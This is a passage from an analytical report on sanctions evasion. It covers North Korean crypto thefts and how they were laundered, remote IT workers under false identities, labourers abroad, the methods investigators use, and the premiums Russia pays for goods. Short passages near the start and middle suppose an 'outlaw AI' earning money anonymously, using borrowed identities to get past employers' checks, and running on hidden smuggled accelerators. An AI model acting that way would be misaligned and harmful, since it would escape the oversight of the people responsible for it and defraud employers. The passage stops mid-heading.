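A state hosting an outlaw AI might not need its own payment network. The US Treasury says that sub-agents created for Russian customers also served Iran's central bank and handled money linked to North Korean cryptocurrency thefts. The evidence it has published on Iran is weaker than the accusation. In the largest example, two related companies received nearly $140 million from firms involved in Iranian sanctions evasion, less than 1 per cent of the total FinCEN counted.

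Copying A7A5 would be harder for such a host. People abroad accept a ruble token partly because they can use rubles to buy Russian oil, grain and metals. A small country with few exports could issue a token just as easily but would struggle to find anyone willing to give dollars for it. It would have to earn dollar stablecoins directly, for example by selling the AI system's work online to customers who did not know or care where it was running.

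## North Korea's cryptocurrency theft and hidden remote workers

North Korea already collects dollar stablecoins and other tokens online. Its hackers steal most of them, and its programmers earn smaller sums by working for foreign companies under false names. Neither activity depends on exporting goods, so the UN's bans on coal and textile exports do not stop either.

Stolen cryptocurrency made up about a third of North Korea's foreign currency income in 2024, according to the monitoring team MSMT's second report, *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). Together with arms sales to Russia, the thefts made up most of that income, which was probably higher than before the UN widened its sanctions in 2016 and 2017. However, the estimate values tokens when they are stolen, and the thieves end up with less.

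### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Five days later the FBI (2025) blamed North Korea and called the hackers' activity TraderTraitor. The MSMT places the TraderTraitor group inside the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency.

The hackers took over the laptop of a software developer at an outside company whose platform Bybit used, stole the developer's credentials and emptied the exchange's wallet, according to the FBI account in Fortune (2026). The MSMT found that North Korea had also robbed DMM Bitcoin in Japan and WazirX in India through outside providers the year before.

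Most of what they took was ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. No company issues ether, so nobody could freeze it in the thieves' wallets. Within days they had converted some of it into bitcoin and other tokens and spread these across thousands of addresses on several blockchains (public ledgers such as Ethereum). The FBI asked exchanges and other services to block any funds from those addresses.

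The thieves still found services that would take the money. They swapped ether for bitcoin through THORChain, a network of independently run computers that does not check customers' identities. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists later traced about $900 million, probably from Bybit, to five accounts at Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, according to Segye Ilbo's *바이낸스, 北 해킹 1조대 암호화폐 세탁 연루*. The accounts' dealings with THORChain had jumped during the ten days when the laundering seems to have taken place. Binance replied that it is technically impossible to block an incoming deposit, but an exchange can still freeze the account afterwards.

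Bybit offered rewards for help in recovering the money, but in April 2025 its chief executive said that only about 4 per cent of it was frozen. The thieves seem to have cashed out nearly all of the money within about seven months. The MSMT says they had converted all of it into ordinary currency by September, which may be a slight overstatement.

### How tokens become cash

After a later theft, Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said hackers have to move stolen funds "off the blockchain" before they can use them (CNA, *Binance freezes assets after US$6.3 billion heist, crypto industry's biggest*). North Korea usually does this through an over-the-counter trader in China, who buys the tokens directly instead of through an exchange. The trader pays in yuan and can resell the tokens to, for example, a Chinese customer who wants to move savings abroad. As with Iran's exchange houses, no bank needs to send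 a payment to the sanctioned country.

The MSMT named six of these traders. It also found that North Korea had used at least 15 Chinese banks to launder money from thefts or remote work. Some of the team's governments had given China most of this information, including names, in 2024.

Brokers elsewhere handle some of the money. Russian intermediaries cashed out about $60 million from the Bybit theft, according to BeInCrypto. In Cambodia, a North Korean cashed out tokens in late 2023 with help from contacts at the payment company Huione Pay. After the MSMT complained, Cambodia's central bank refused to renew Huione Pay's licence, but the company reportedly kept operating.

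North Korea doesn't have to convert all of its tokens to cash. Its officials have used stablecoins in deals for military equipment and copper. If more foreign dealers accept stablecoins, North Korea will depend less on the Chinese traders, although the dealers will need somewhere to spend or exchange them.

### What North Korea has stolen each year

The MSMT counts only thefts it can attribute to North Korea with high certainty, so its totals tend to be low. For 2024 it found $1.19 billion, while the tracking firm Chainalysis found $1.34 billion. Its 2025 count stops in September. The US State Department later said that North Korea had stolen another $400 million in the three months after the report (O'Kane 2026, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*). For 2026 the best total comes from TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, which runs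 to 30 October.

| Period | Stolen | Whose count | Largest theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.19 billion | MSMT | DMM Bitcoin, $308 million |
| January to September 2025 | $1.65 billion | MSMT | Bybit, $1.46 billion |
| All of 2025 | Over $2 billion | US State Department | Bybit |
| January to October 2026 | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs | Binance, $6.36 billion |

A few large thefts account for most of the money, so a government could hardly plan its yearly spending around it. Three of the 31 thefts that the MSMT lists for 2024 brought in 70 per cent of that year's total. According to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026), North Korean hackers took about $643 million in the first half of 2026, mostly from Drift and KelpDAO, two decentralised finance platforms (financial services that run on blockchains without a bank or broker). In September they took roughly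 $388 million from the exchange Bitget. Without the Binance theft at the end of October, the total for the year so far would be about $1 billion, or half of what they stole in 2025.

### Stolen money and spendable money

On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, most of it in around 20 minutes. Two days later the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, but did not publish its evidence. President Trump told reporters the same day, "We don't know if it's North Korea", according to Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026). North Korea denies the theft. The attribution is probably right. Three tracking firms had used blockchain records to link the theft to earlier North Korean ones, and the Justice Department has since repeated the accusation in court.

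Tether, Circle and other companies helped freeze nearly $3 billion of the tokens within a day, as Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports. On 23 November the Justice Department put the amount frozen, seized or returned at over $2.9 billion, about 46 per cent of what the hackers took. It also asked a court to order the forfeiture of $1.1 billion of this, held in Circle's stablecoin USDC. If the court agrees, Circle will issue the same amount in new tokens and give them to the US authorities, according to Gulf News' *US moves to recover $1.1 billion stolen in Binance hack*. Whatever the court decides, the thieves cannot use the frozen tokens while the freeze lasts.

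Elliptic, another tracking firm, estimated in November that about $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the theft. That leaves roughly $1 billion that is neither frozen nor in those wallets. The launderers have presumably moved some of it on, and some has been lost to fees and falling prices.

North Korean hackers took about $628 million from Binance on the Tron blockchain, and Tether froze 60 per cent of it. The hackers laundered nearly all of the rest within two days, according to an analyst cited in The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026). When they used THORChain, they lost about 12 per cent to fees and slippage, which is the worse price a seller gets on a large order.

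They held most of their ether and bitcoin for longer, which also cost them money. Ether traded at about $2,180 the day after the theft. Elliptic's figures imply a price of around $1,700 in late November, more than a fifth lower, and bitcoin had fallen by about as much.

By then the launderers had sent over $600 million through THORChain, though this may count some funds twice (Howcroft, *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul*). Another $342 million had gone through coinjoins, transactions that combine bitcoin from several sources to hide which coins came from where. These steps hide the trail but do not produce cash. Elliptic says the thieves still need someone like an over-the-counter broker for that, and have not yet cashed out the great majority of the money (Infobae, *Hackers norcoreanos usan plataformas cripto poco conocidas*, 2026).

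If the thieves eventually sold the $2.35 billion at a 12 per cent loss, they would have about $2.1 billion before paying the brokers. That is a third of the headline figure, but it is about as much as North Korea stole in all of 2025, and enough to buy tens of thousands of AI accelerators if anyone would sell them. Reuters put the headline figure at about a sixth of North Korea's estimated GDP, so $2.1 billion would be between 5 and 6 per cent of GDP.

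The large freeze was unusual. Newsmax's *Trump Admin Moves to Forfeit $15M From NKorea Hackers* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the Justice Department was seeking to forfeit about $15 million linked to four thefts from 2023 totalling $382 million. That is about 4 per cent, similar to the share frozen after the Bybit theft. At Binance the thieves took many stablecoins, and their issuers reacted within minutes. A fast reaction would have helped much less at Bybit, where most of the stolen money was ether.

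### Remote workers under borrowed names

The Justice Department also announced five guilty pleas that November, from people in the United States and Ukraine who had helped North Koreans get remote IT jobs at American companies. Some lent their own identities, and others supplied false or stolen ones. The employer sent a laptop to a helper's home in the United States, and the helper kept it running so that the North Korean could connect from abroad and appear to be working in America.

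The employer pays wages to what looks like an ordinary employee. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* describes how the money then moves through payment services, stablecoins, bank accounts that helpers obtained by fraud, and sometimes shell companies registered in the United States. The workers belong to front companies that the North Korean state controls, including one attached to Office 39, the party office that manages money for the leadership, and several that belong to the defence ministry.

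The five defendants' schemes affected more than 136 companies and earned North Korea over $2.2 million. That is about $16,000 per company, a few months' pay at most, so many of the jobs were probably short or part-time, although the helpers also took a share of the pay.

Workers typically earn between $3,500 and $10,000 a month. The MSMT counted 1,000 to 1,500 of them in China, by far the largest group abroad. Others were in Russia, Laos, Cambodia and four African countries. At those rates, the group in China would earn between $42 million and $180 million a year. Remote workers inside North Korea would add to this, but the total still looks small beside a single theft like Bybit.

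Some of the workers reach clients through other contractors. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025) reports that North Korean animators worked on projects for companies including Amazon and HBO Max. Amazon said that an animation studio it used had hired the subcontractors and that they never had access to its systems. A company that checks only its own staff would miss workers hired this way.

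Some workers also steal from their employers. The MSMT attributes nine of the 2024 thefts to IT workers, but these brought in only $23 million, under 2 per cent of the year's total. Its list omits a larger theft, of ether worth $62.5 million, from the online game Munchables by workers who were probably North Korean. According to 38 North, they then struggled to move the ether off the network where the game ran. The state's professional hackers are evidently much better at laundering.

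Governments now also warn employers about extortion, where a worker copies company data and demands money not to release it. A worker whose employer has found him out is about to lose his wages anyway, so he has little reason not to try it.

### AI tools and the employers' response

Fortune (2025) reports that North Korean workers have used AI to appear to live in another country, such as the United States. In Europe, they have used AI-generated profiles to register on job platforms and apply to defence contractors, according to CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion*. North Korean hackers use large language models to write deceptive messages, analyse code and automate laundering, according to Oramas's *North Korea Has Stolen Nearly $3B in Crypto* (2025). These tools probably save time, but nobody has measured how much more money they bring in.

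AI was also the bait in the Binance theft. Elliptic reports that one of the exchange's engineers installed a tampered copy of an AI programming tool in June 2026.

An outlaw AI system that could do this kind of programming would not need the human workers. It would still need borrowed identities, a way past the employer's checks, and accounts to receive its pay.

Employers have started to catch more of the applicants. Amazon alone has blocked over 1,800 suspected cases, according to ThaiCERT's *North Korea Amasses Over $2 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2025). That is more than the number of IT workers the MSMT counted in China, presumably because one person applies under several names. The MSMT advises companies to check that a new employee's bank details match their identity documents, and to avoid paying wages in cryptocurrency.

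CSIS reports that as American enforcement, including prosecutions, increased in the second half of 2024, some North Korean remote workers turned to employers in Germany, Portugal, Britain and other European countries, where checks were weaker.

### Labourers abroad

North Korea also sends people abroad for ordinary work, which the Security Council banned in 2017. The MSMT estimates that there are between 35,600 and 101,280 of these workers, including 20,000 to 70,000 in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, where some build military drones. The figure of around 100,000 in the September 2026 report is the top of that range. The workers earned the North Korean government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025.

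These estimates are hard to reconcile. The average labourer in Russia earns about $7,500 a year, and pay in China can be as little as a fifth of that. Even at the Russian rate, it would take 60,000 workers to earn $450 million. Either the true number of workers is well above the bottom of the range, or the income includes earnings from much better-paid people such as the programmers. An IT worker on $3,500 a month earns more than five times as much as the average labourer in Russia.

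The state takes 80 to 90 per cent of the labourers' wages. In some cases it demands more than they earn, so they go into debt to the government. It also closely controls their movements and their contact with outsiders.

Governments can find North Korean labourers more easily than thieves or programmers, because a builder or factory hand needs a visa, a local employer and somewhere to live. For the same reason, the work can hardly continue on this scale without the host government's consent. Russia has given many of the workers student visas to disguise their work. Between 10,000 and 20,000 workers left China from 2023 to 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived in the year to January 2026.

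IT workers can move more easily if a host country becomes unfriendly. Chinyong, an IT company under the defence ministry, used to keep teams in Dubai and now has them in Vladivostok and in Vientiane, the capital of Laos.

If China and Russia both sent the North Koreans home, most of the labourers' income would disappear, since the two countries host nearly all of them. Part of the programmers' income would continue, because some already work from Pyongyang and other North Korean cities. The hackers could keep stealing from home, though the country's internet connections run through China and Russia. But without the Chinese traders and banks, they would have much more trouble turning what they stole into spendable money.

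## How investigators expose evasion, and what they cannot see

Investigators often find evasion by comparing records that should agree, such as a ship's broadcast position and a satellite photograph of the same waters. Detecting a flow of goods or money means showing that it exists, while attributing it means naming the people who send, carry and receive the goods or money. Stopping it requires someone who can seize the cargo, freeze the account or arrest the trader, and often the only government that could do this does not want to.

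### Ships that stop broadcasting

In mid-August 2023 two Russian cargo ships, the Angara and the Maria, began sailing between Rajin in North Korea and Dunai, a secure port in Russia's Far East. On 16 October RUSI's *North Korea may be sending arms to Russia for Ukraine war* (2023) reported at least five round trips. The ships had switched off their AIS signals shortly before the first trip, according to the Sun Journal, so the researchers had to find them in satellite images. Analysts can recognise a ship in such images by its dimensions and visible features. They need the images even when a ship is broadcasting, because the signal can be false, as when the tanker Yuk Tung posed as another vessel.

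The satellite images proved that the ships had carried hundreds of containers from North Korea to Russia, but could not show what was inside. The claim that the containers held munitions rested partly on timing. Around the time the trips began, munition pits grew rapidly at the Russian depot near Ukraine that American officials named as the containers' destination.

The Moscow Times (2023) noted that Moscow and Pyongyang had denied any arms deals. On 2 January 2024 a missile struck Kharkiv. Conflict Armament Research's *Documenting a North Korean missile in Ukraine* (2024) records that investigators examined the wreckage about a week later and identified the missile as North Korean. The wreckage could not show what any particular container had held, but it made the denials very hard to believe.

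The two months between the first trip and RUSI's report is fast for this kind of work.

### Customs records from both ends

An export should appear in the customs records of both the country it leaves and the country it enters. If the goods reach Russia through a third country, researchers have to infer part of the route. The Norwegian Helsinki Committee's *Investigation into sanctions violations* inferred it in two ways.

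It first compared the exports of 21 Western countries to Russia's neighbours with their level in earlier years, allowing 20 per cent for normal growth. It classed anything above that as "excessive" and probably bound for Russia. The excess came to 18.7 billion euros between March 2022 and May 2023. Turkey's excess was larger than its total exports to Russia, so some of the goods must have gone elsewhere. The researchers therefore cut the Turkish figure by 45 per cent.

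This method only suggests diversion. The researchers also dropped months in which exports fell below the baseline, which tends to push the total up. Even if trade just fluctuated around its usual level, adding up only the months above that level would show an excess.

The second method was to add up Russian and Kazakh customs records of imports from Europe in 17 groups of sanctioned, war-relevant goods. These imports peaked at about $400 million in December 2022. The records are better evidence because both states use them to collect duty, but they omit much of the trade through Belarus and Armenia.

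Customs records usually lead only as far as the importer. The Insider's *Sovereign cyberpunk*, an investigation of Russian data centres, found it almost impossible to follow an individual server part from customs to its final user. In another investigation, The Insider matched customs records with data on sales inside Russia and identified about 160 firms that had dealt with leading arms makers in 2024, though it thinks there are many more.

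Researchers typically work with trade data that is a year or more old. Russia has withheld most of its customs data since 2022, so they depend on leaked copies or copies sold by data firms. When Reuters reviewed an American trade blacklist in 2025, the latest complete month of Russian data it had was December 2023, according to The Standard's *US blacklist on China is riddled with errors, outdated details*.

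### Parts recovered from weapons

Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation, examines weapons recovered in war zones. Its investigators photograph the markings on each part and ask the manufacturer who bought it. They then ask the buyer the same question, and continue until the trail ends. CAR sent more than 1,500 such requests about Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons between February 2022 and April 2025, according to *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025).

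Two of the parts CAR traced came from North Korean missiles it examined in March and September 2024. A European company had legally exported both to a distributor in Hong Kong, one in December 2017 and the other in April 2021. The reported customers were three wholesalers in China. One had attended trade shows with North Korea since at least 2009, and Kim Jong Il had reportedly visited it.

The wreckage proves that the parts reached a North Korean missile. The wholesaler's history suggests who diverted them, but another dealer could have bought them in between. Many cheap parts have no serial number, so the maker cannot say which customer received a particular one. Others are counterfeits that the company named on them did not make.

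Results also depend on which wreckage investigators can reach. Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* linked 75 per cent of the parts in the Kharkiv missile to American companies. In the larger sample of North Korean missiles that Hayes describes, the share was 48 per cent.

CAR found these two parts about three to seven years after they were shipped, though some of that time passed before anyone fired the missiles. Drones can yield evidence much sooner. An Iranian Shahed recovered in Ukraine on 22 April 2023 contained a voltage converter that a Chinese company had made that January.

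Investigators could not use this method on a state hosting an outlaw AI, because the smuggled accelerators would stay inside a guarded building. They would have to rely on purchase records or on inspections, and smugglers have already deceived inspectors with dummy servers.

### Company registers

The US Treasury sanctioned Emily Liu, a Chinese trader, and three of her companies in 2017 for supplying electronics to an Iranian maker of radars and missile guidance systems. The Wisconsin Project's *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole* uses company filings to show how the network kept operating afterward.

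In 2014 Liu's sister hired a company secretary in Room 1605A of a Hong Kong office block. Such firms file a company's papers and often lend it an address. Two of the sanctioned companies used that firm, and both later dissolved. In 2024 Liu's brother-in-law set up a company called Micro Device through a firm in Room 1605 that had the same owner as the first.

The filings prove that Liu's relatives kept returning to the same people for new companies, but not what the companies bought, which investigators have to learn from invoices, messages or customs records. American prosecutors revealed the full extent of the network only in January 2024, when they charged Liu and three others over purchases going back to 2007. In October 2025, the US Commerce Department began to require licences for controlled goods sent to Rooms 1605 and 1605A, nine months after the company secretary had moved out.

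A shared address is much weaker evidence than a shared director or a family tie. More than 1,400 entities were based at the 16 addresses the Commerce Department listed in 2024. Reuters checked almost 100 Chinese and Hong Kong companies on the blacklist and found wrong or outdated details for 26. One address was the warehouse of Doris Au, a door-lock seller whose firm has a name similar to that of the blacklisted Win Key Ltd. Her bank froze her account, and she puts her losses at over $600,000. Russian customs data show that Win Key Ltd shipped $147 million of goods to Russia in 2023, none of it from her warehouse.

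### Blockchain tracing

Anyone can see a payment on a public blockchain within minutes, but the record identifies the sender and recipient only by their addresses. Investigators look for groups of addresses that seem to have one owner. To identify that owner, they may send a broker a small payment and see where it goes, or use records seized from an exchange.

According to RUSI, the United States linked services connected to the Moscow exchange Garantex to payments for KB Vostok, a Russian drone developer. The blockchain ledger can prove that tokens moved between two addresses, but investigators need other evidence to show who controlled the addresses or that the tokens paid for drone parts.

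Over-the-counter brokers exploit this gap by constantly changing deposit addresses. Some also run many customers' money through a single account at a legitimate exchange. RUSI therefore warns that an apparent fall in crypto crime may only mean that investigators can see less of it.

Investigators can still identify the culprit quickly after a large theft, when many firms are watching the same wallets. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft within five days. Ordinary trade payments attract less attention and may go unnoticed for years.

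### What happened after exposure

Exposure led to the closure of Garantex, but only about three years after the United States sanctioned it, and its successor, Grinex, kept some of the business. American and European authorities could seize Garantex's servers because the servers were within their reach, unlike a data centre inside a hostile state.

Publicity did not stop the arms shipments from Rajin. The Angara had been under American sanctions since May 2022, more than a year before it started on the route, according to Lloyd's List's *Commercial shipping ‘used for North Korea-Russia munitions shipments’*. On 8 January 2024, almost three months after RUSI's report, a satellite photographed what was probably the same ship loading containers at Rajin with its AIS off, according to CSIS. Hayes cites a count of at least 64 munitions shipments from North Korea to Russia between September 2023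 and March 2025. Both governments wanted the trade, and the ships did not need to stop at any other country's port.

In Hong Kong, a blacklisted trader can set up a new company faster than officials can list it. Denis Makkaveev, a freight forwarder whose firm the United States blacklisted in 2023, told Reuters that he had set up two new companies in less than a week. Reuters also found that 20 of the 92 listed companies it visited had exported restricted goods worth a total of $7.5 million to Russia in December 2023. Some of those 20 may not have been listed at the time, because the sample included companies added in 2024.

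The Hong Kong government says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral sanctions. Researchers quoted in ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia’s war in Ukraine* (2026) blame a "patchwork approach" to enforcement for leaving such routes open. Sanctions listings have some effect on the middlemen. The company secretary that had used Room 1605 resigned from Micro Device about a month after the US Treasury sanctioned it.

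### Why the totals can be too low or too high

Most totals are too low because they count only detected evasion. They also depend on how much proof the researchers require. StateWatch's *At Least $200M Worth of Microchips, Military and Dual-Use Equipment Reached Russia* reports that the Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation combined customs data, company registers and recovered parts to document more than $200 million of supplies passing through Hong Kong. The New York Times examined nearly 800,000 shipments of restricted goods by more than 6,000 companies and arrived at a total of almost $4 billion. The Times investigation was broader, so the two totals do not contradict each other.

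Headlines can distort such figures further. The Tom's Hardware headline *$4 billion in restricted US chips flowed to Russia* adds that the chips went through one Hong Kong address. The Japan Times (2024), which carried the New York Times investigation, says that at least four companies used the office.

Other totals can be too high. FinCEN's figures on Iran come from banks' suspicious-activity reports, which include some innocent trade. Totals can also rise because investigators are looking harder, as happened when analysts identified more of A7's wallets. Hong Kong may appear in so many cases partly because its company register is public, which makes a network easier to find there than in a place where ownership records are closed.

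The people who produce the figures often have a stake in them. Governments want to show that an adversary is cheating or that their own sanctions are working, and tracing firms sell their services to governments and exchanges. Conflict Armament Research depends on Ukrainian authorities for access to missile wreckage, and the European Union and the German foreign ministry helped pay for its *North Korean missiles produced in 2024 used in Ukraine* (2024). This does not make the findings wrong, and a marked part that a manufacturer can check is harder to slant than an estimate of total trade.

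### The MSMT and the missing UN panel

The MSMT bases its reports on information from its eleven member governments and on open sources. It says it cannot independently verify everything it takes from the media, but has high confidence in its findings because they fit what its members know. Outsiders often cannot check this because they do not see the underlying intelligence. The UN panel also relied on governments for some of its evidence, including its estimates of fuel and coal smuggling.

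Before publishing its September 2026 report on labourers, the MSMT notified 35 countries, including nearly all those the report names. The MSMT printed replies that contained substantial new information, and offered to publicise the efforts of countries that investigate or send workers home.

Some governments have acted on the 2025 report on North Korean IT workers. Argentina froze assets and began investigating a woman accused of laundering the workers' pay, and Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger, according to *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026). Laos confirmed that 19 of the North Koreans named in the report had entered the country and said all had left by 2025, but it denied that several of the companies in the report existed.

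Despite the title of Greig's article, the MSMT is not a UN body, which makes its findings easier to reject. The UN panel answered to the Security Council and included Chinese and Russian experts, so Beijing and Moscow could not easily dismiss its work as a rival bloc's. A government outside the coalition could act on a panel finding without seeming to take Washington's side. North Korea now calls the MSMT a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*).

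The eleven governments seem to recognise the problem. Their statement on the September report, the FCDO's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, urges the Security Council to bring back the panel at its former strength, though Russia could veto that too.

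## The cost of evasion in price, delay and quality

The customs records that expose evasion also show some of what it costs. Most entries give a value and a quantity, so economists can estimate how much more a sanctioned buyer pays than other buyers. The best studies are of Russia, and all find that it pays more, but their estimates of the difference range from about 20 per cent to 300 per cent. There is much less evidence on late deliveries and faulty goods.

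### Measuring the price premium

Economists calculate the price premium like this:

premium = (price Russia pays ÷ price other buyers pay − 1) × 100

If other buyers pay $10 for a part and Russia pays $20, the premium is 100 per cent. At a premium of 300 per cent, Russia pays $40, four times what other buyers pay.

Customs forms rarely give a usable price, so economists divide the value of the goods by their number or weight. The result, called a unit value, can rise even if no seller has raised a price, for example if Russia starts buying larger bearings or better machine tools under the same product code.

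### The Bank of Finland study

The Bank of Finland's Institute for Emerging Economies found that prices of export-controlled Chinese goods sold to Russia rose 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while prices of similar goods sold to other countries rose 9 per cent, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia*. The prices Russia paid therefore rose about 72 per cent relative to those other countries paid (1.87 / 1.09 ≈ 1.72).

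Turkish sellers charged Russia 25 to 55 per cent more compared with other markets, according to The Moscow Times. Ma (2025), in *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*, gives the same range but compares it with Turkey's other exports.

The two accounts also differ on the 87 per cent figure, which The Moscow Times calls an average and Ma calls a median. The mean and median could be far apart. If five goods rose in price by 20, 50, 87, 150 and 900 per cent, the median rise would be 87 per cent but the mean would be 241 per cent. A median seems more likely, because journalists often write "average" for either measure but seldom write "median" unless the study did.

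The institute's example of ball bearings is easier to check. The value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose 76 per cent from 2021 to 2024, while the quantity fell 13 per cent, so the unit value roughly doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.02). The unit value of tapered roller bearings nearly quadrupled.

### KSE's two figures

The KSE Institute looked only at the 50 types of common high-priority goods. It found that Russia paid China a premium of about 300 per cent in 2025, but that the premium across all of Russia's suppliers was below 50 per cent for most of the war. Risinger and Hilgenstock add that the premium across all suppliers fell in 2025.

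These figures are compatible, even though China supplies about three-quarters of the goods, because KSE measured them against different prices. It compared what Russia pays China with what China's other customers pay, and what Russia pays all its suppliers with what importers everywhere else pay on average. Suppose China sells a part to most customers for $1 and to Russia for $4, while the world average is $3 because many buyers choose a more expensive German or Japanese version. Russia then pays 300 per cent more than China's other customers but only 33 per cent more than the world average. Russia also buys some wireless equipment and simple electronics from other suppliers at a discount, which lowers the all-supplier figure further.

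The premium Russia pays for Chinese goods is smallest for integrated circuits and for wireless and other basic electronics. For computer-controlled machine tools it settled near 300 per cent in 2025. Russia used to buy most of these machines from the sanctioning countries and now has little alternative to China. Some of that premium may reflect better machines, if Russian factories are replacing German equipment with the most advanced Chinese models while China's other customers buy simpler ones.

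The premium did not rise immediately after President Biden's order of December 2023, although many banks then began to refuse Russian payments. Either importers fairly quickly found other ways to pay, or they paid the extra cost in agents' fees, which would not appear in an exporter's customs records.

### Why the estimates differ

One reason is that the Bank of Finland measured a change since 2021 and KSE measured a level. KSE found that Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it wanted better goods, bought in small quantities or had little bargaining power. If that premium was, for illustration, 130 per cent, Russia was paying 2.3 times the normal price. A further relative rise of 72 per cent would take it to almost four times the normal price, a premium close to KSE's 300 per cent. The two results therefore need not conflict.

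The studies also treat extreme values differently. A median is unaffected by how far the extreme prices lie from the rest. KSE instead capped each price at the 90th percentile of world prices that month, which limits the error from misreported quantities but would also hide part of any extortionate price. It then weighted goods by quantity, so a cheap component bought by the million counts for far more than a machine tool. KSE warns that the results depend heavily on such choices.

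*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) compared what each country charged Russia with what it charged other buyers for the same product, before and after the invasion. The delivered price of high-priority goods from countries that had not sanctioned Russia rose by 122 per cent.

*Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) used trademarks in Russian customs records to show that goods under Western brands rose about 20 to 25 per cent more in price than the same products under brands from countries such as China. The estimate leaves out any increase common to both. If a Chinese brand doubled in price and a Western one rose by 150 per cent, the estimated difference would be only 25 per cent.

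| Study | Goods | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Finland | Export-controlled goods from China | Prices in 2021 | Up 87%, against 9% for other buyers |
| KSE Institute, China only | High-priority goods | What China's other customers pay | About 300% premium in 2025 |
| KSE Institute, all suppliers | High-priority goods | What all other importers pay | Under 50% premium for most of the war |
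| Emlinger and Lefebvre | High-priority goods from non-sanctioning countries | The same countries' prices to other buyers, before and after the invasion | Up 122%, including delivery |
| Chupilkin and colleagues | Western brands | Other brands of the same product | Up 20–25% more |

Officials sometimes quote the highest numbers. The EU's sanctions envoy said in December 2024 that Russia was paying "up to" 300 per cent more for battlefield products, according to The Irish Times' *Sanctions on Russia a constant game of ‘cat and mouse’* (2024). For the goods Russia most wants, a rough doubling in price since the invasion fits most of the evidence better.

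### Who gets the extra money

Emlinger and Lefebvre had both exporters' customs declarations, which leave out freight and insurance, and Russian importers' declarations, which include them. Across all Russian imports, exporters' prices rose by about 9 per cent, and freight and insurance added about 3 per cent. They conclude that most of the increase went to sellers, who could charge more once Western competitors had left.

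This explanation is less convincing for high-priority goods. By their estimates, exporters' declared prices for these goods rose by about 45 per cent, while the ratio of the delivered price to the declared price rose by more than 50 per cent. Suppose a part was once declared at $100 on export and $110 on arrival. It would now be declared at $145 and about $245. It is hard to believe that shipping and insuring one small electronic part costs $100. Some of the gap is probably profit that a middleman takes between the two declarations.

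Russia has little power to refuse the markup, whoever collects it. The Moscow Times reports that a source close to the Russian government told Reuters that China's treatment of Russia was sometimes "outright robbery". Another source said that Russia could not have made a single missile without Chinese technology.

### Delay

The best evidence on delay comes from the Bank of Russia. In November and December 2022 it surveyed 1,974 firms, mostly manufacturers, for Karlova and Puzanova's *Российская обрабатывающая промышленность в условиях санкций* (2023). In 2022, 79 per cent of the firms had trouble importing materials and components. Of the firms that had trouble, 89 per cent had interruptions or delays, and 41 per cent completely lost their supply of at least some imported items.

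By the end of the year, 30 per cent of all the firms had solved the problem, another 30 per cent were still arranging new suppliers, and 19 per cent saw no way to replace everything they had lost. Large stocks built up earlier kept many factories running. Even so, 32 per cent did not have enough materials to meet demand.

The survey counted firms that had delays but didn't record how long the delays lasted, so a bearing three weeks late counts the same as one six months late. It also covered industry in general, and arms factories probably get scarce parts first. Deliveries may have become more regular once traders settled on routes through Hong Kong and Turkey, then less regular when banks became more cautious in 2024.

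### Quality and service

About a third of the firms in the survey that bought equipment in 2022 had to accept worse equipment than they wanted. Materials were less of a problem. Among firms that had solved their supply problem by switching to another foreign maker's materials, about a quarter accepted lower quality for some items.

Emlinger and Lefebvre also think that quality fell, but they infer this from prices. Before the war, Russia paid 78 per cent more for goods from the sanctioning countries than for the same products from elsewhere. This suggests that the new suppliers' goods are worse, though they may just be cheaper to make.

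In October 2022 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the share of defective chips in shipments from China had risen from 2 to 40 per cent since the invasion. This is the best-known claim about quality, but it came from one anonymous source, according to Shen's *Defect rate of Chinese chips shipped to Russia surged*. Thubron (2022), in *You get what you pay for*, restated it as a 1,900 per cent increase in the failure rate, which is correct arithmetic but makes an anecdote look like a measurement. The source's explanation is at least plausible. Russian buyers were now dealing with intermediaries instead of factories, which weakened quality control, according to The Insider's *Share of defective microchips from China to Russia*.

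Even if the claim were true, it would matter less than it sounds. A buyer who throws away 40 per cent of the chips must buy 167 to get 100 good ones, compared with 102 at the old rate. Each working chip would cost about 63 per cent more, or about 3.3 times as much as before the war if the price per chip had also doubled. Testing every chip would add to the cost. The greater danger is a chip that passes the test but fails in flight.

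There seem to be no reliable figures for how many of the chips are counterfeit or secondhand, though Conflict Armament Research has found counterfeit parts in weapons. Lost warranties and service are just as poorly documented. A factory that gets a German machine tool through a Dubai trader can hardly ask the maker to send a technician. The closest measure comes from the Bank of Russia survey, in which 70 per cent of firms had trouble importing spare parts for their equipment.

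### A buyer who will pay anything

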